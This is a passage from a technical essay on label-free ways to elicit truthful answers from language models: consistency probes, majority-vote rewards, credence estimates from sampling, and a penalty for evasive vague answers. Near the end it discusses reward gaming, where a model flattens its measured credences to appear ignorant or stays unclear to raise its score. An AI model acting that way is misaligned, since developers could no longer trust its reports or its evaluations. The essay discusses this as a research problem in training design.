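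The method still worked fairly well. Across five models, the probes were right an average of 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for probes trained on the correct answers. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80% to 71%, the probe's accuracy did not fall.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the two terms could not explain this success. They proved that any feature that divides questions into two groups can achieve a perfect score. To test whether this mattered in practice, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews that the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many learned to identify the added word perfectly. When the text instead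 mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

The probes seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's internal activity, which is sometimes the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. When they also mixed math problems with political claims that have no agreed answer, the methods were about as confident on the political claims as on the math. Excluding "50% for everything" is reasonable, but a good method would still allow 50% where it is the right response.

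### Training on a model's own answers

Later methods use consistency to train the model itself. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model label a set of claims as true or false, and search for the labels with the highest score:

α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is a sum of log probabilities, and α sets its weight. The second part is meant to prevent giving every claim the same label, which would make the labels easy to predict. For math problems, it counts a contradiction whenever two different answers to one problem are both labeled true. As stated, this rule would still allow every claim to be labeled false.

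Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at checking math solutions and recognizing common misconceptions. The method failed when the correct answer depended on something the model could not have guessed. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a matching theoretical result, that such training succeeds when the original model is already a good guide to the data, so the truth of the trained model's answers depends on what the original model had learned.

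Majority voting, the method behind Qwen's zeros, is simpler. The developer samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that match the most common one. One variant, Co-Reward, adds the paraphrase check by giving a second point to answers that match the most common answer to a reworded question.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what voting does to a problem with two possible answers. If the model gives one of them with probability p, and the vote has three samples, the average push toward that answer is proportional to:

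p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Voting therefore has a built-in confidence term that moves the model away from 50% toward whichever answer it already favors, true or false. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that rewards that come only from the model itself sharpen its existing preferences, which helps if its confidence tracks correctness and does harm otherwise. In their experiments, performance first rose and then fell.

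*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. On average, voting changed the five models it tested in the same direction as correct labels would have. A training step combines many problems, and wrong votes on unrelated problems mostly cancel out. On 82% of 76 problems where one model's majority vote was wrong, the combined step still favored the correct answer. The canceling depends on the errors being unrelated. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction, but reversing the same share by a common rule did. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions.

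Researchers have tried several ways to stop a model from settling on one answer for everything:

- Ding added a bonus for varied answers across problems. In a small network this prevented the original collapse, but a different one took its place and accuracy still suffered.
- *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) excludes the final answer from the text that training reinforces, so that the model learns only from its reasoning. When training on the test problems themselves, this beat majority voting by 4.24 points.
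- Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, train the model to check its own answers and discard votes that fail. Its accuracy as a checker rose from about 55% to over 85%, though it learned to check from majority votes.
- In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only proposes an answer, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, decides whether to reward it.

The last method checks answers against an external standard of truth, but only for problems with formal proofs. For open-ended questions, *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores each response by how predictable its text is to a second model. This prevents a model from earning rewards just by agreeing with itself. But a response like "It depends on many factors" is usually predictable, so the reward could favor vague answers again.

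### Agreement between samples as a measure of credence

If a developer can't find out whether an answer is true, the best substitute is the model's credence in it. One way to estimate this is to ask the same question many times. If the model names Yale in eight of 20 replies, Harvard in six, Stanford in four and NYU in two, the estimated credences are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Ellinger and Groh's rule of 16 matching replies out of 20 is a threshold on this kind of estimate. With 20 samples, the estimate is rough. If the model names Yale 38% of the time in the long run, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 100 samples.

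The estimate also depends on how the developer asks. If a model always answers "one of the four", its answers will be perfectly consistent, but the developer will learn nothing about the individual schools. The developer has to ask for a single school, even if that would be a poor answer to give a user. Developers can also set how random a model's replies are, and at the lowest setting almost every reply will be the same, however uncertain the model is.

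The more serious problem is stable false beliefs, such as Gemma's wrong birth year for Harold Urey. More samples will only confirm that the model repeats the error. The developer can look for this problem by checking, on questions with known answers, whether answers with 80% agreement are true about 80% of the time. If only 60% are true, the developer can lower the estimates accordingly. But this correction may not carry over to the questions that matter here, which nobody can check. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures on such questions may go unnoticed.

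Agreement also stops being informative once training rewards it. Qwen's zeros, for example, agreed perfectly. A developer who wants to measure credence by agreement should therefore sample from a copy of the model that has not had this training.

### Separating honest coarseness from evasion

"One of the four" is a fair answer from a model with no idea where Latif will go, and an evasive one from a model that is nearly certain of Yale. A fixed penalty for vagueness would treat both models alike. A better penalty compares the answer with the best one the model could have given, judged by its own credences:

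shortfall = highest expected score of any answer − expected score of the answer given

Any of the earlier scoring rules could be used to calculate the expected scores. The table uses Ellinger and Groh's p(1 + G) − 1, where p is the answer's probability and G is its content. G is 1 for a single school, 0.5 for two, 0.21 for three and 0 for all four.

| Credences (%): Yale, Harvard, Stanford, NYU | Best answer | Its expected score | Shortfall of "one of the four" | Shortfall of "Yale" |
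|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | One of the four | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 38, 30, 20, 12 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | Yale | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

The penalty for answering "one of the four" is zero for the uninformed model, very small for the moderately informed one, and 0.94 for the one that is nearly certain. The last column shows that the formula also penalizes claiming too much. A developer who wants to penalize only vagueness can apply the formula only to answers less informative than the best one.

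The shortfall measures how well an answer uses the model's credences, not whether those credences are accurate. A model that is wrongly 97% sure of NYU has no shortfall when it says "NYU". Finding that error requires another method, such as testing the model on questions with known answers.

The penalty also gives the model an incentive to appear ignorant. If the model can flatten its measured credences to 25% each, "one of the four" becomes its best answer and the penalty disappears. A proper score would discourage this, but computing one requires knowing the true answer. When that is unavailable, the developer should measure credences separately from the answer being scored, preferably in a copy of the model that is not trained with the penalty.

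For an open-ended question, the developer also needs a list of complete answers. EMPO, a training method that He and colleagues review, groups a model's replies by meaning. These groups could serve as the list, but the developer would first have to deal with the coarse replies. For example, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" would form separate groups even though both can be true.

### Answers with unclear truth conditions

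All of this requires the grader to know what an answer rules out. If a model says that a man went to college "somewhere near New York", for example, it's unclear whether that rules out Yale. The simplest remedy is to ask what would count against the answer, as in "Would you be wrong if he went to Yale?" Popper's complaint about after-the-fact reinterpretation suggests asking this before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues do something similar with their forecasting questions, each of which comes with detailed criteria for deciding how it turned out.

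Consistency checks can help detect vague answers. If we ask the model in two different ways whether Yale would make its answer right or wrong, and its replies conflict, then its answer has no settled meaning.

If the model doesn't clarify a vague answer, the grader can score its weakest reading, which excludes only what the answer clearly excludes. For "somewhere near New York", that reading is "Yale or NYU". With the original credences, it has a 50% chance of being true and a content of 0.5, so its expected score is −0.25. The vague answer therefore gets the same score as "Yale or NYU".

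The grader must use the same reading of an answer to measure its content and to judge its truth. Suppose the grader credits the answer with the content of "NYU" but counts it as true if Latif goes to Yale. The answer's expected score then rises to 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the model gains 0.25 by being unclear.

On the weakest reading, "It depends on many factors" and "He may well go to Yale" exclude no school, so they score the same as "one of the four". This can give ordinary speech too little credit, because someone who says "He may well go to Yale" usually means that Yale is more likely than the others. To credit that, a grader has to ask for a probability. "At about noon" is hard to score for a different reason, because there is no exact time at which it becomes clearly false. A grader could ask the model for the earliest and latest times it would accept and score the answer as that range.
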